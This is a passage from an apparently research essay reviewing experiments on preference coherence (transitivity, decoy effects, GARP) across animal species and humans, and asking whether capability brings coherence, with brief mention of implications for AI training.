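The experiments on coherence support Stanovich's premise in some conditions but not in others. Full preference cycles are uncommon in most of the species tested, and the mice, starlings and trained rhesus monkeys did well. But decoys led slime moulds, frogs and capuchins to violate regularity, and all 12 gray jays failed moderate stochastic transitivity. Slime moulds presumably lack all three complications (manners, symbols and wishes about their own desires), so an organism can choose incoherently without them.

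Zilhão thinks Stanovich has confused two of the senses of "rational" that Kacelnik distinguished. Stanovich assumes that animals maximize fitness and that an animal that does so will normally choose consistently, so he looks for something special about humans to explain why they don't. Zilhão accepts that an animal that consistently maximized its fitness would be consistent in some respect. But it could still choose inconsistently among the foods an experimenter offers it, because the food that is best for its fitness may depend on how hungry it is. If so, human inconsistency may not need a special explanation. Zilhão concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees choose no more consistently than people.

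The first part of this reply is convincing, but its conclusion needs evidence from comparable tests, which are scarce. Evans (2014), in *Rationality and the illusion of choice*, raises a related doubt. People have several layers of goals, and an experimenter usually judges them by only one. Animals may seem to do better because that standard is a closer fit for them.

### Do people have preference cycles?

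Researchers have applied the same statistical test of transitivity to people and jays, which allows a fairly direct comparison. When Regenwetter and his coauthors repeated Tversky's 1969 experiment, only one of 18 students clearly failed the test, compared with four of the 12 jays. The students chose between gambles and the jays between raisins, so we can't conclude much about the two species, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that people are less coherent than jays. Pfefferle and colleagues describe violations of transitivity as relatively scarce in both human and animal data.

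*Measurements of Rationality* (Sleboda and Sokolowska, 2017) uses job candidates to illustrate Tversky's explanation for the cycles he reported. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence, but compares experience instead when candidates differ by less than 15 IQ points. The scores here are invented.

| Candidate | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 6 |
| Y | 110 | 4 |
| Z | 120 | 2 |

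The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z for their experience, but Z over X for intelligence. The same kind of rule might explain the cycles in honeybees and jays. Tversky showed that even a person who weighs every feature can form a cycle if they compare options feature by feature and don't respond to differences in proportion to their size. Giving each candidate an overall score before comparing them prevents cycles, as long as the scores stay the same.

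Sleboda and Sokolowska tested 209 adults online. Each participant helped an imaginary friend choose between pairs of options with three equally important features, shown as bars of different heights. For half of the participants, the options were apartments described by rent, location and neighbourhood. The others saw the same bars without being told what they stood for. The task included seven sets of three choices that could form cycles. About 52% of participants formed no cycles, compared with the roughly 13% expected if everyone had chosen at random.

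It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 48% had cyclic preferences. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the wrong option by accident in a fraction e of choices. Their choices form a cycle in two cases. Either they slip only when choosing between A and C, or they slip in both of the other choices and get that one right. The probability of a cycle is therefore

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

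If e is 10%, the chance of a cycle in one set is 9%, and the chance of no cycles in seven sets is 0.91⁷, or about 52%. People with perfectly transitive preferences who chose wrongly 10% of the time would therefore produce the observed figure. The experiment can't show that this happened, because each participant saw each pair only once.

Studies have directly measured such slips in people. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 252 people compared the importance of different motives, and 8% of the sets of three were intransitive. When the same people compared ages, heights and weights, which have a true order, 2.6% of the sets were still intransitive. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* reports an average of 4% for motives among 94 students, about 60% of whom had no violations. Someone who answered "more", "less" or "equally" at random would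 violate transitivity in about 52% of sets (14 of the 27 possible patterns). The rate may be higher for motives than for ages, heights and weights because some people's motives conflict, or only because motives are harder to compare.

Sleboda and Sokolowska's results slightly support Stanovich's point about context. Of the people choosing between apartments, 47% were fully transitive, compared with 57% of those who saw unlabelled bars. By the formula above, slip rates of about 12% for apartments and 9% for bars would explain this difference. Thinking about real rents and neighbourhoods might distract people or lead them to ignore the instruction to treat all three features as equally important.

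### When do decoys work on people?

Decoy effects are a better reason to doubt that people are coherent. Huber, Payne and Puto were the first to find violations of regularity, in experiments that asked students to choose between products such as cars and beers, described with numbers for features like price and quality.

Later experiments found that the decoy effect depends heavily on how people learn about the options. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that decoys worked when numbers described the options, but generally not when people looked at pictures or tasted the products. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy is unlikely to work if people

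- already have a strong preference between the original options;
- can't easily see that the decoy is worse;
- differ in how much they care about each feature;
- strongly like or dislike the decoy itself.

Rath and colleagues describe a later experiment with films that met these requirements and found an effect of zero.

The classic decoy experiments described options to people with numbers, whereas animals see, smell or taste their options. When people choose in a similar way to animals, decoys seem to have little effect on them, but even food that capuchins couldn't reach strongly changed their choices. The tasks were very different, so this doesn't prove that people are more coherent than capuchins. But using the classic experiments to compare species would understate how coherent people are.

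Rath and colleagues think many of the failures have a simpler cause, which is that the decoy was worse than both other options. Consider a rectangle 10 units wide and 5 high (the target), another 5 wide and 10 high (the competitor), and a decoy 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy looks like a smaller version of the target, but its area is 40 and the other two each have an area of 50, so anyone who compares areas will find the decoy worse than either.

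Suppose people compare the options in pairs, give a point to the winner of each comparison and choose the option with the most points.

| Comparison | Decoy worse than target only | Decoy worse than both |
|---|---|---|
| Target and decoy | Point to target | Point to target |
| Target and competitor | Tie | Tie |
| Competitor and decoy | Tie | Point to competitor |
| Total | Target 1, competitor 0 | Target 1, competitor 1 |

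A decoy gives the target an advantage only if it helps the target more than the competitor. Rath and colleagues designed star-like shapes to meet this condition. When 67 students compared the shapes in pairs, they chose the target over the decoy much more reliably than they chose the competitor over the decoy. This difference was smaller with rectangles. In further experiments that showed three shapes at once in a triangle, the stars produced a decoy effect, but the rectangles produced none on average. Earlier researchers had sometimes found a reversed effect with rectangles in a triangle.

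Like the rhesus monkeys' rectangle task, this experiment tests how people judge shapes, not what they want. But it suggests that the size of a decoy effect depends on how easy the options are to compare, which is also central to Natenzon's explanation of the frogs' choices. One species may therefore show a larger decoy effect than another only because its decoy was easier to compare with the target.

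### From seven-year-olds to adults

People also differ in capability, so we can check whether more capable people have more coherent preferences. This avoids some problems of comparing species, because everyone can take the same test.

In 2001, William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry published a test of whether children's choices satisfy GARP. Participants chose a bundle of snacks and juice boxes from each of 11 budget lines. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds satisfied GARP, compared with just over 60% of the 11-year-olds and about 65% of undergraduates.

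The improvement in coherence between ages 7 and 11 fits the idea that capability brings coherence, because children become much more capable over those years. But the lack of much improvement after 11 doesn't fit, since undergraduates can solve many problems that 11-year-olds can't. The test was hard enough to show further improvement, because about a third of the undergraduates failed it. Perhaps satisfying GARP takes only basic skills that most children have by 11, such as keeping track of quantities and staying interested for 11 choices.

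Rath and colleagues list young children among the groups in which researchers have found the decoy effect, so it doesn't require an adult's ability to reason about prices and quality ratings. This doesn't tell us whether the effect grows or shrinks with age. To find out, researchers would need options that children and adults understand equally well, since a child who can't read a table of numbers might seem immune to the decoy only because they didn't notice it was worse.

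In 2014, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman reported the best-known evidence on adults, an experiment with more than 1,000 people in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide money between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts varied. Choi and colleagues measured consistency with Afriat's efficiency index, which equals 1 when choices satisfy GARP. The average was about 0.88, meaning budgets would have to shrink by about 12% for the contradictions to disappear.

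Younger, more educated and higher-income adults were more consistent. Among people with similar incomes and education, those who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15% to 19% more household wealth. This suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory, but wealth could also affect consistency, or a third factor such as carefulness could affect both.

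A high score could come from careful calculation or from a very simple rule, and the index alone can't distinguish them, so it doesn't simply measure skill at arithmetic. Someone who always put half of their money into each account would satisfy GARP without any calculation, as would the imaginary worm that always divided its pumps equally. People who fail are often trying something more ambitious, such as taking advantage of a good exchange rate, but not doing it the same way every time.

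### Does cognitive ability help?

In 2008, Stanovich and Richard West reported that many well-known biases are unrelated to cognitive ability among university students. Other biases are weaker in students with higher cognitive ability. The table lists examples of both kinds.

| Bias | Example | Weaker in abler students? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Choosing differently when the same outcomes appear as lives saved or lives lost | No |
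| Certainty effect | Preferring a sure prize, but switching when both chances of winning shrink in proportion | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Continuing with something because of money already spent | No |
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Betting on red 70% of the time because red comes up 70% of the time | Yes |
| Belief bias | Accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is true | Yes |

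The first two biases are the most relevant here. A framing effect can make someone prefer A to B under one description and B to A under another, and the certainty effect violates the independence axiom, as in the Allais paradox. Neither bias was weaker in more able students. The biases that were weaker in those students are mostly mistakes that simple arithmetic or logic would correct. This is evidence against the idea that capability makes people coherent in general, though university students vary less in ability than the whole population, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

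The way researchers test people probably also affects how coherent they appear. In a typical framing experiment, each person sees only one version of the problem, so even an able student can't correct an inconsistency with the other. People who see both versions often agree that the two are identical and that the wording shouldn't have affected them, according to Stanovich's contribution to Chater, Felin and colleagues (2017), *Mind, rationality, and cognition*. Most people also endorse an axiom of rational choice after violating it, and those who think harder about it are more likely to accept it.

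Stanovich takes this to mean that people often go with an intuitive answer because they don't make the effort to check it. Ability helps once they notice a conflict, but it doesn't guarantee they will look for one. This fits AI Impacts' first condition for self-correction, that the agent must be able to detect its own incoherence.

*Do the birds and bees need cognitive reform?* (2000) objects to using intelligence to justify the axioms. It argues that if simple creatures violate a rule in their natural environments, this counts more against the rule than against the creatures. That is a fair objection to calling every violation a mistake, but it has no bearing on whether more able people are more consistent, which we can measure without deciding whether they should be.

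Whether people who score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test make more transitive choices depends on the task. Sleboda and Sokolowska gave their participants this test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks when lily pads that double in area every day covered half a lake, if they took 48 days to cover all of it. The tempting answer is 24 days, and the right one is 47. Among people who chose between unlabelled bars, each correct answer was associated with 0.18 more transitive sets out of seven, or about half a set for all three. Among people who chose between apartments, there was no detectable relationship.

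Fewer slips could explain a difference this small. The reflection test also partly measures skill with numbers, which would help more with bare bars than with apartments. However, Sleboda and Sokolowska sorted participants by the rule that best described their choices, and found that people could be transitive without doing well on the reflection test.

| Rule | Fully transitive |
|---|---|
| Choose the option with the highest total score | 66% |
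| Choose the option that is good enough on every feature | 77% |
| Choose the option that is best on one feature | 40% |
| No consistent rule | 30% |

People who looked for an option that was good enough on every feature had lower reflection scores than those who added up the features, but they were at least as transitive. This is partly a result of the method, since a person had to follow a rule in at least 10 of 12 choices to count as using it, and the researchers checked largely the same choices for cycles. Still, it shows that a person can be consistent by sticking to an undemanding rule.

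Sticking to one way of thinking may also make people more coherent. Stanovich suggested that people who rely entirely on intuition might be more consistent than people who mix intuition with deliberate reasoning. Sleboda and Sokolowska describe an experiment by Ayal and colleagues in which encouraging analytical thinking made people's choices more transitive in analytical tasks, and encouraging intuition did the same in intuitive tasks. If that is right, deliberate reasoning doesn't always make people more coherent.

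More able people may therefore do better on these tests mostly because they pay closer attention, handle numbers better and choose rules that suit the task. To test whether their preferences are also more coherent, researchers would have to offer each person the same pairs many times, as they did with the jays, and check whether cycles or decoy effects remain after accounting for occasional mistakes.

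## Does coherence rise with capability across species?

The experiments don't show coherence rising with capability. The table below lists their main results, ordered roughly by neuron count. The counts are approximate, and those for frogs, hummingbirds and gray jays are guesses based on related species.

| Organism | Neurons | Condition | Result | Quality of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slime mould | None | Regularity | Fails: a decoy raised one food's share from about 50% to 80% | One choice per slime mould |
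| *C. elegans* | 302 | Transitivity | About 3% of triples form cycles | One cycle recurred over 14 days, but in groups of worms |
| *C. elegans* | 302 | GARP | Passes on average | Easy: a random chooser would pass 87% of the time |
| *Temnothorax* ant | Under 1 million | IIA | Lone ants fail, colonies pass | Few lone ants |
| Honeybee | 1 million | Transitivity | 3 of 15 bees have a cycle | Could be chance |
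| Honeybee | 1 million | Regularity | Passes, but fails IIA | The decoy may just have drawn visits from one flower |
| Túngara frog | Millions | Regularity | Fails: a phantom raised one caller's share from 37% to 61% | Many frogs, no training or food |
| Mouse | Tens of millions | Transitivity, IIA, regularity | Passes all three | Hundreds of choices per mouse, but no trade-offs |
| Hummingbird | Tens of millions | IIA | Fails | Hunger may have differed |
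| Starling | Hundreds of millions | Transitivity, IIA, regularity | Mostly passes | Good control of hunger, but few birds |
| Gray jay | Hundreds of millions | Transitivity | All 12 fail the moderate form | 50 choices per pair from each jay |
| Capuchin | Billions | Regularity | Fails: a phantom raised one food's share from 42% to 75% | The decoy always lay beside its target |
| Rhesus monkey | Billions | Transitivity | No cycles in 141 triplets | Four monkeys with months of training |
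| Rhesus monkey | Billions | Independence axiom | Fails 22 of the 54 clearest tests | Three monkeys with long training |
| Great apes | Tens of billions | IIA | Probably a mild failure | Only 12 trials per decoy |
| Human | 86 billion | Transitivity | 1 of 18 students clearly fails | Same statistical test as for the jays |
| Human | 86 billion | Regularity | Fails when numbers describe the options, often passes otherwise | Most tests differ from those for animals |
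| Human | 86 billion | GARP | About 65% of undergraduates pass | 11 choices per person |

Regularity shows no trend. Slime moulds and capuchins have very different brains, or none, and both fail badly, while honeybees, mice and starlings pass.

Full cycles are uncommon in almost every species, so transitivity tests can show only a limited trend. The clearest failures come from gray jays, which probably have several times as many neurons as the mice that passed. On the same statistical test, one of 18 students clearly failed, compared with four of 12 jays, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. The other two conditions provide even less evidence, because the table has GARP results only for worms and people, and a test of the independence axiom only for monkeys.

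A modest trend could still exist. The mice only had to rank amounts or chances of water, whereas the capuchins faced decoys designed to tempt them. If the two species had swapped tasks, their results might have reversed. But a strong trend should be visible even in data this uneven, because monkeys would almost never fail a condition that slime moulds fail badly.

### How can we rank species by capability?

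Neuron counts are convenient because they can be compared across all organisms, including those with no neurons. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) argues that the best anatomical guide to a vertebrate's cognitive capacity is the number of neurons in its pallium, the part of the brain that includes the cerebral cortex in mammals. A minke whale has about a third as many cortical neurons as a gorilla or an orangutan, which have 8 to 9 billion. The paper therefore predicts that whales' cognitive capacity falls between that of monkeys and great apes, but there is little behavioural evidence to test this.

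Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues are more sceptical of neuron counts as a measure of cognitive ability in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), their reply to critics in a dispute about how clever *Tyrannosaurus rex* was. They know of only one study that compared measured neuron counts with behaviour and allowed for shared ancestry, and it was about how often wild birds invent new ways of feeding. Body mass explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, so large animals tend to rank highly regardless of their cognitive ability. Neuron counts are least reliable for comparing distantly related species with very different brains, as the table does.

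Brain size has the same problem and some others. According to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (2024), the brains of parrots and songbirds contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Elephants and whales have much larger brains than people do. Dividing brain size by the size expected for an animal's body size doesn't solve this. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System* (2022) points out that the resulting ranking of capuchins and gorillas doesn't match their cognitive ability.

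It would be better to measure what animals can do. The largest attempt tested self-control in 567 animals from 36 species, as Yong (2014), in *This is How You Study The Evolution of Animal Intelligence*, describes. There were two tasks:

- In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else. It had to search in the new place and not the old one.
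- In the other, an animal learned to reach into the open end of an opaque cylinder for food. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to keep going round to the end, although it could now see the food through the side.

Species with larger brains scored higher, and absolute brain size predicted scores better than brain size relative to body size. Among primates, brain size and dietary variety together explained about 82% of the variation in scores.

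Later work found many exceptions. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that these birds matched apes on the cylinder task with far smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018) reports that great tits, whose brains are smaller still, came close with a score of 80%. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalysed the moved-food task and found that monkeys and apes were the only group that clearly beat chance, although the comparison included only three bird species.

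It is also unclear how well these tasks measure capability. The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar told Yong that they were foraging tasks "and nothing more", so a link with diet was unsurprising. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) distinguishes holding back a useless movement, which the cylinder task requires, from giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Parrots are very good at waiting for the larger reward, and the paper raises the possibility that the cylinder task is a poor measure of their self-regulation.

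The self-control scores couldn't rank most of the species in the table anyway, because slime moulds, worms, honeybees, frogs and starlings were not among the 36 species scored. A single ranking of capability may not make sense either. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) criticises treating parts of the brain as general-purpose computers that differ between species mainly in their capacity. A hummingbird that remembers hundreds of flowers and an ant that finds its way home may be good at different things, and there may be no answer to which is more capable overall.

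### Has anyone tested the trend formally?

Nobody seems to have published a statistical analysis of whether coherence rises with capability across species. Such an analysis would have to account for shared ancestry. If six species of monkey ignored decoys and six species of bee didn't, the twelve species might provide only about two independent pieces of evidence, because each group may have inherited its behaviour from a common ancestor. Monkeys and bees also differ in many ways besides capability.

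Schulz (2024), in *Phylogenetic Economics*, argues that comparisons of how animals choose should correct for ancestry, and says that researchers have not yet investigated the relevant correlations. Existing meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, provide little groundwork for this. Mizuno, Lagisz and colleagues, in *Systematic mapping and bibliometric analysis of meta-analyses on animal cognition*, found 49 meta-analyses, of which only four dealt with decision-making and only 11 used a model that corrects for ancestry.

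Schulz describes a pattern that would count against the idea that capability brings coherence. In the endowment effect, an animal values something more once it owns it, so it might refuse to swap a nut for a raisin but also refuse to swap a raisin for a nut. Researchers have found this effect in people, chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and capuchins, but have not clearly established it in any non-primate. Perhaps only fairly capable animals have this inconsistency. However, few other animals may have been suitably tested, and the primates could all have inherited the effect from a common ancestor.

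### Comparing close relatives

Two closely related species share most of their anatomy and history, so there are fewer explanations for any difference in how they choose.

In *Context-dependent preferences in wild fruit bats*, Hemingway, Aversa and colleagues (2021) let 18 Jamaican fruit bats choose between ripe banana and papaya, with and without unripe banana as a decoy. The decoy raised preference for ripe banana over papaya by 20 percentage points on average, which violates IIA. Ripe banana's share of all the fruit taken also rose, from 51% to 65%. Under regularity, adding an option should not raise the share of an existing one, so the bats as a group violated regularity too. Hunger is an unlikely explanation, because the shift remained among the 12 bats that never ate the decoy. The evidence from individual bats is weaker. Eleven shifted towards ripe banana and four away from it, and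 only two of the shifts were significant.

Three of the same researchers had already tested frog-eating bats, which belong to the same family as the fruit bats and often live in the same forests. Frog-eating bats hunt by listening for frogs, and decoy calls did not change which of two frog calls they preferred. In another experiment, their choices were transitive. Hemingway and colleagues suggest that diet may explain the difference, since fruit bats, honeybees and hummingbirds all eat sugary food from plants and respond to decoys. Hunting prey that can escape might favour different rules for choosing.

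This shows how much coherence might vary between related species, but there is no evidence that frog-eating bats are more capable than fruit bats. The tasks also differed. The fruit bats might have taken unripe banana as a sign that more banana would soon be available, whereas the frog-eating bats chose between sounds. Hemingway and colleagues suggest repeating the fruit test with unripe papaya, which should push bats towards papaya if the decoy itself is responsible.

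*Decision rules diverge between sympatric Featherfin cichlids* (Tomasek, Dunster and colleagues, 2026) compares two fish species from Lake Tanganyika, *Aulonocranus dewindti* and *Cyathopharynx furcifer*, on the same task. Their last common ancestor lived about two million years ago. Males of both species build sand bowers to attract females and quickly remove anything that falls in. The researchers scuba-dived to the bowers, dropped in 3D-printed shells and recorded which shell each fish removed first.

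Both species removed larger shells before smaller ones and had similar preferences among colours. Their choices differed when size and colour conflicted. Given a small orange shell and a larger brown one, six of eight *Cyathopharynx* significantly preferred to remove the orange one first. Only three of 16 *Aulonocranus* had a significant preference, and they didn't all prefer the same shell. *Aulonocranus* also took longer over these conflicts than over simple choices, while *Cyathopharynx* was quicker. Tomasek and colleagues conclude that *Aulonocranus* weighs both features and *Cyathopharynx* relies on only one. They suggest this comes from a difference in attention, perhaps because *Aulonocranus* builds among complicated rocks and *Cyathopharynx* on flat ground.

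*Aulonocranus* then took a decoy test. Adding a smaller brown shell significantly changed the preferences of three of 14 fish, and not all in the same direction. A colour decoy had no significant effect on the preferences of any of 12 fish. In an earlier experiment, *Aulonocranus* had also shown more self-control than *Cyathopharynx*, which might suggest that the more capable species is more coherent.

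But *Cyathopharynx* never took the decoy test, because the test requires an animal that is indifferent between the two original options. A fish that goes by one feature can also be coherent, since always removing the orange shell first would be perfectly consistent. The decoy, a small brown shell, was also weak because it was worse than both of the others, and Rath's experiments with shapes suggested that such a decoy may give neither option an advantage. A test for preference cycles would be fairer because it doesn't require indifference, so both species could take it. Researchers could offer shells of several sizes and colours, two at a time, and see whether fish that go by one feature form more cycles than fish that weigh both.

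### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked scientists to rank 60 things by intelligence or coherence. Four volunteers had chosen the list, which included animals and other organisms, well-known people, human institutions and machine learning models. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis that more intelligent things are less coherent.

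Raters were told to judge coherence by how well a single fixed utility function could explain a thing's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings and found that raters tended to judge more intelligent living creatures to be less coherent than less intelligent ones. The same pattern held within institutions and within machine learning models. The survey led to a 2026 study of the errors that AI models make.

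The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Random disagreement would make a relationship harder to find, so it can't easily explain the result. But the raters may have understood the question differently, in which case the average ranking doesn't measure any one thing. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

A more basic problem is that the survey measured opinions about behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein notes that people may find intelligent creatures harder to understand and mistake this for incoherence. Crows, for example, might be as coherent as sea anemones although we understand fewer of their actions. Behaviour can also be easy to describe without being an effective way to pursue a goal, as when a sea anemone closes on whatever touches it or a moth circles a lamp all night.

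Critics also pointed out that a creature with more abilities has more ways to make a visible mistake. We call a person foolish for running the heater with the window open because they could have closed the window. A thermostat that keeps the heater running wastes just as much energy, but we don't think it is undermining itself, because it can't close windows. An ape could therefore look less coherent than a worm even if it made fewer mistakes in the choices both could face.

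The list of institutions has a selection problem. If institutions become well known by being either clever or single-minded, nobody will think to list those that are neither. The less clever institutions on the list will then tend to be single-minded, so the two traits will seem opposed even if they are unrelated in institutions generally. This matters less for animals, which rarely become well known for being single-minded.

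Even if the survey is right, more intelligent agents could still be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that

effective capability ≈ total capability × fraction used coherently

If total capability doubles while the fraction falls from 80% to 60%, effective capability rises by half, from 0.8 to 1.2.

To avoid relying on opinions, Sohl-Dickstein proposes measuring the share of a scarce resource, such as time or food, that an animal uses for things unrelated to survival and reproduction. But this would measure how well an animal's behavior serves its fitness rather than how consistently it chooses.

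### An experiment that could settle it

The best test would give many species the same task and measure each animal's coherence separately. It might work like this:

1. Choose pairs of closely related species in which one solves a wider range of problems, and confirm this with several different tasks.
2. Teach each animal five options that trade the amount of food against the delay before it arrives, scaled to the species' appetite and patience.
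3. Make up any differences in how much the animals eat, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues did for starlings.
4. Offer each animal all ten pairs of options many times, and mix in trials with decoys throughout, as Marini and colleagues did for capuchins, so that drifting preferences don't look like decoy effects.
5. Include some pairs in which one option offers more food sooner, to measure how often each animal chooses wrongly by accident.
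6. Test each animal for cycles and decoy effects after allowing for these accidents, and only then compare species.

The fifth step matters because accidental slips can produce cycles on their own. Designing the test so that some mistakes lose an animal much more food than others would also help separate the effect of capability from that of larger losses.

Comparing related species in pairs makes the test simple. If capability made no difference, the more capable species would be more coherent in about half of the pairs. With ten pairs that don't overlap on the evolutionary tree, the more capable species would be more coherent in nine or more only about 1% of the time.

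No single laboratory keeps this many species, but laboratories already collaborate in projects such as ManyBirds and ManyPrimates. According to Mizuno and colleagues, these projects use the same registered procedure everywhere and report failures as well as successes, which would also reduce the bias towards publishing decoy effects. The task would suit birds and mammals best, though it might also work for some fish and bees. Slime moulds and worms would need a different task, so the experiment couldn't cover every species in the table.

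## Why does natural selection leave incoherent choice in place, and would AI training?

All 12 gray jays failed moderate stochastic transitivity, and frogs and capuchins violated regularity, although biologists had reason to expect coherent choices. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but a hummingbird can't count its future offspring while it chooses between flowers. Bateson explains that biologists therefore expect it to maximize something it can track that goes along with leaving more offspring, such as the energy it gains per minute. If it did this perfectly, each flower would have a single value, and the bird's choices would satisfy transitivity and regularity.

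Some of these animals may not have been making mistakes. Others may have made mistakes that a small brain can't easily avoid, or that reduce survival and reproduction too little for selection to remove.

### When the best choice depends on the other options

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) uses a mathematical model to show that an animal can violate transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) while maximizing its rate of food gain. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model's premises are that the options present now indicate which are likely to be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

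A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a cycle. A bird can find 2 units of food a minute elsewhere, so it gives up 2 units for each minute it spends eating one item.

| Prey | Food | Time to eat | Gain after the cost of time | If the bird eats something else first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 12 units | 4 minutes | 4 units | Stays for 2 minutes |
| Moth | 9 units | 3 minutes | 3 units | Leaves at once |
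| Fly | 4 units | 1 minute | 2 units | Leaves at once |

If the bird sees the beetle and the moth, it should take the beetle, because whichever it eats, the other will be gone when it finishes. If it sees the moth and the fly, it should take the moth. But if it sees the beetle and the fly, it should eat the fly first. The fly takes only a minute to eat and the beetle will still be there afterward, so the bird gains 6 units from the two instead of 4 from the beetle alone. So it picks the beetle over the moth, the moth over the fly, and the fly over the beetle. It also violates regularity, because adding the beetle to a choice between the moth and the fly makes it switch from the moth to the fly.

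An experimenter who took away whatever the bird didn't choose would see a preference cycle, and the bird would lose food by following its usual rule. In the wild, the same rule gets it the most food. The bird's choices are coherent if we describe its option in the wild as "the fly now and the beetle next".

Earlier models relied on changes in the animal's own condition. Bateson suggests that a small bird in winter may do best to maximize its chance of surviving the night, and this can depend heavily on its reserves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bird has time to visit one of three places before dark:

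- The hedge has 4 units of food 95% of the time and 8 units otherwise.
- The field has 6 units 60% of the time and nothing otherwise.
- The barn has 8 units 35% of the time and nothing otherwise.

The table gives its chance of surviving if it needs 3, 5 or 8 units to last until morning.

| Food needed | Hedge | Field | Barn | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 100% | 60% | 35% | Hedge, field, barn |
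| 5 units | 5% | 60% | 35% | Field, barn, hedge |
| 8 units | 5% | 0% | 35% | Barn, hedge, field |

On any one evening, the bird has a transitive ranking and makes the choice most likely to keep it alive. But if the three levels of need are equally common, then over many evenings it will choose the hedge over the field, the field over the barn, and the barn over the hedge, each two thirds of the time. This one bird produces the same totals as the three crows did together.

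These models show that natural selection can favor a rule that produces inconsistent choices, but not that any of the animals in the experiments were following such a rule. The food model suits foraging jays better than frogs choosing a mate. It also suggests that an animal should stop choosing inconsistently once it learns that the food it leaves behind always disappears, but the capuchins' decoy effects didn't fade over ten sessions.

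A defender could reply that the rule is inherited, so ten sessions wouldn't change it. Houston, McNamara and Steer point out in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may work equally well where an animal evolved, but some may do very badly in a new environment such as a laboratory. Vasconcelos and colleagues give this explanation for their starlings' wasteful preference for early information. The idea is reasonable, but it would be easy to invent a natural environment where any given mistake makes sense, so it needs evidence about what the animal actually encounters in the wild.

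### Values that shrink in company

Nerve cells can fire only so fast, which limits the range of values they can represent. Suppose a brain had to represent everything from 0 to 5,000 on one fixed scale from 0 to 1. Values of 50 and 40 would become 0.010 and 0.008, and random variation in firing would hide the difference. Brains can reduce this problem by representing each value relative to the others present. In the standard formula, called divisive normalization, the signal for option i is

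rᵢ = vᵢ / (σ + Σⱼ vⱼ)

where vᵢ is its value, σ is a constant, and the sum covers every option present, including i. With σ at 10, values of 50 and 40 become 50/100 and 40/100. Values of 5,000 and 4,000 become about 0.55 and 0.44, so the same cells can handle both choices.

The disadvantage appears when a third option arrives. If it is worth 30, the total rises from 100 to 130.

| | Two options | Three options |
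|---|---|---|
| Signal for the option worth 50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Signal for the option worth 40 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Difference before rounding | 0.100 | 0.077 |

If the noise in the signals stays the same, a smaller difference between them leads to more errors. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in each signal, an animal comparing just the first two options would pick the better one about 76% of the time before the third option was added and 71% of the time afterwards. This change in the odds of choosing one over the other violates IIA.

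Dividing both signals by the same number doesn't by itself produce a decoy effect, though. It pushes choices towards an even split whichever of the two options the third one resembles, so it can't explain why a decoy favours the option it resembles. If the two signals start out equal, as in many decoy experiments, they stay equal. To get a decoy effect, the third option has to reduce one signal more than the other, as some smells did in the worms that Cohen and colleagues tested.

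The evidence in people is also mixed. In 2013, Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported that monkeys and people chose less accurately between two options as the value of a third rose, as the formula predicts. In 2020, Sebastian Gluth and colleagues reported no such effect in two preregistered experiments, one of them a direct replication with people. More valuable third options did attract people's gaze, so they may affect choice through attention. Brains use normalization widely in vision and other senses, but it isn't clear how much incoherent choice it causes.

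Cohen and colleagues suggest that incoherent choice may result from a good compromise between behaviour and the limits of the nervous system. The mice passed every test they took and starlings passed most of theirs, so Cohen and colleagues go too far when they say that every animal tested has behaved irrationally. They take this irrationality as a sign of general computational principles, which, if they exist, might apply to artificial networks too.

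### Mistakes that cost almost nothing

Few wild animals encounter a money pump, because the trader in the earlier example needed an animal that would hand back what it had just chosen, and most animals eat what they choose. Bateson adds that animals rarely face the choices economists study, in which several options are available at once and taking one rules out the rest. A predator more often meets prey one at a time and has to decide whether to attack or keep searching.

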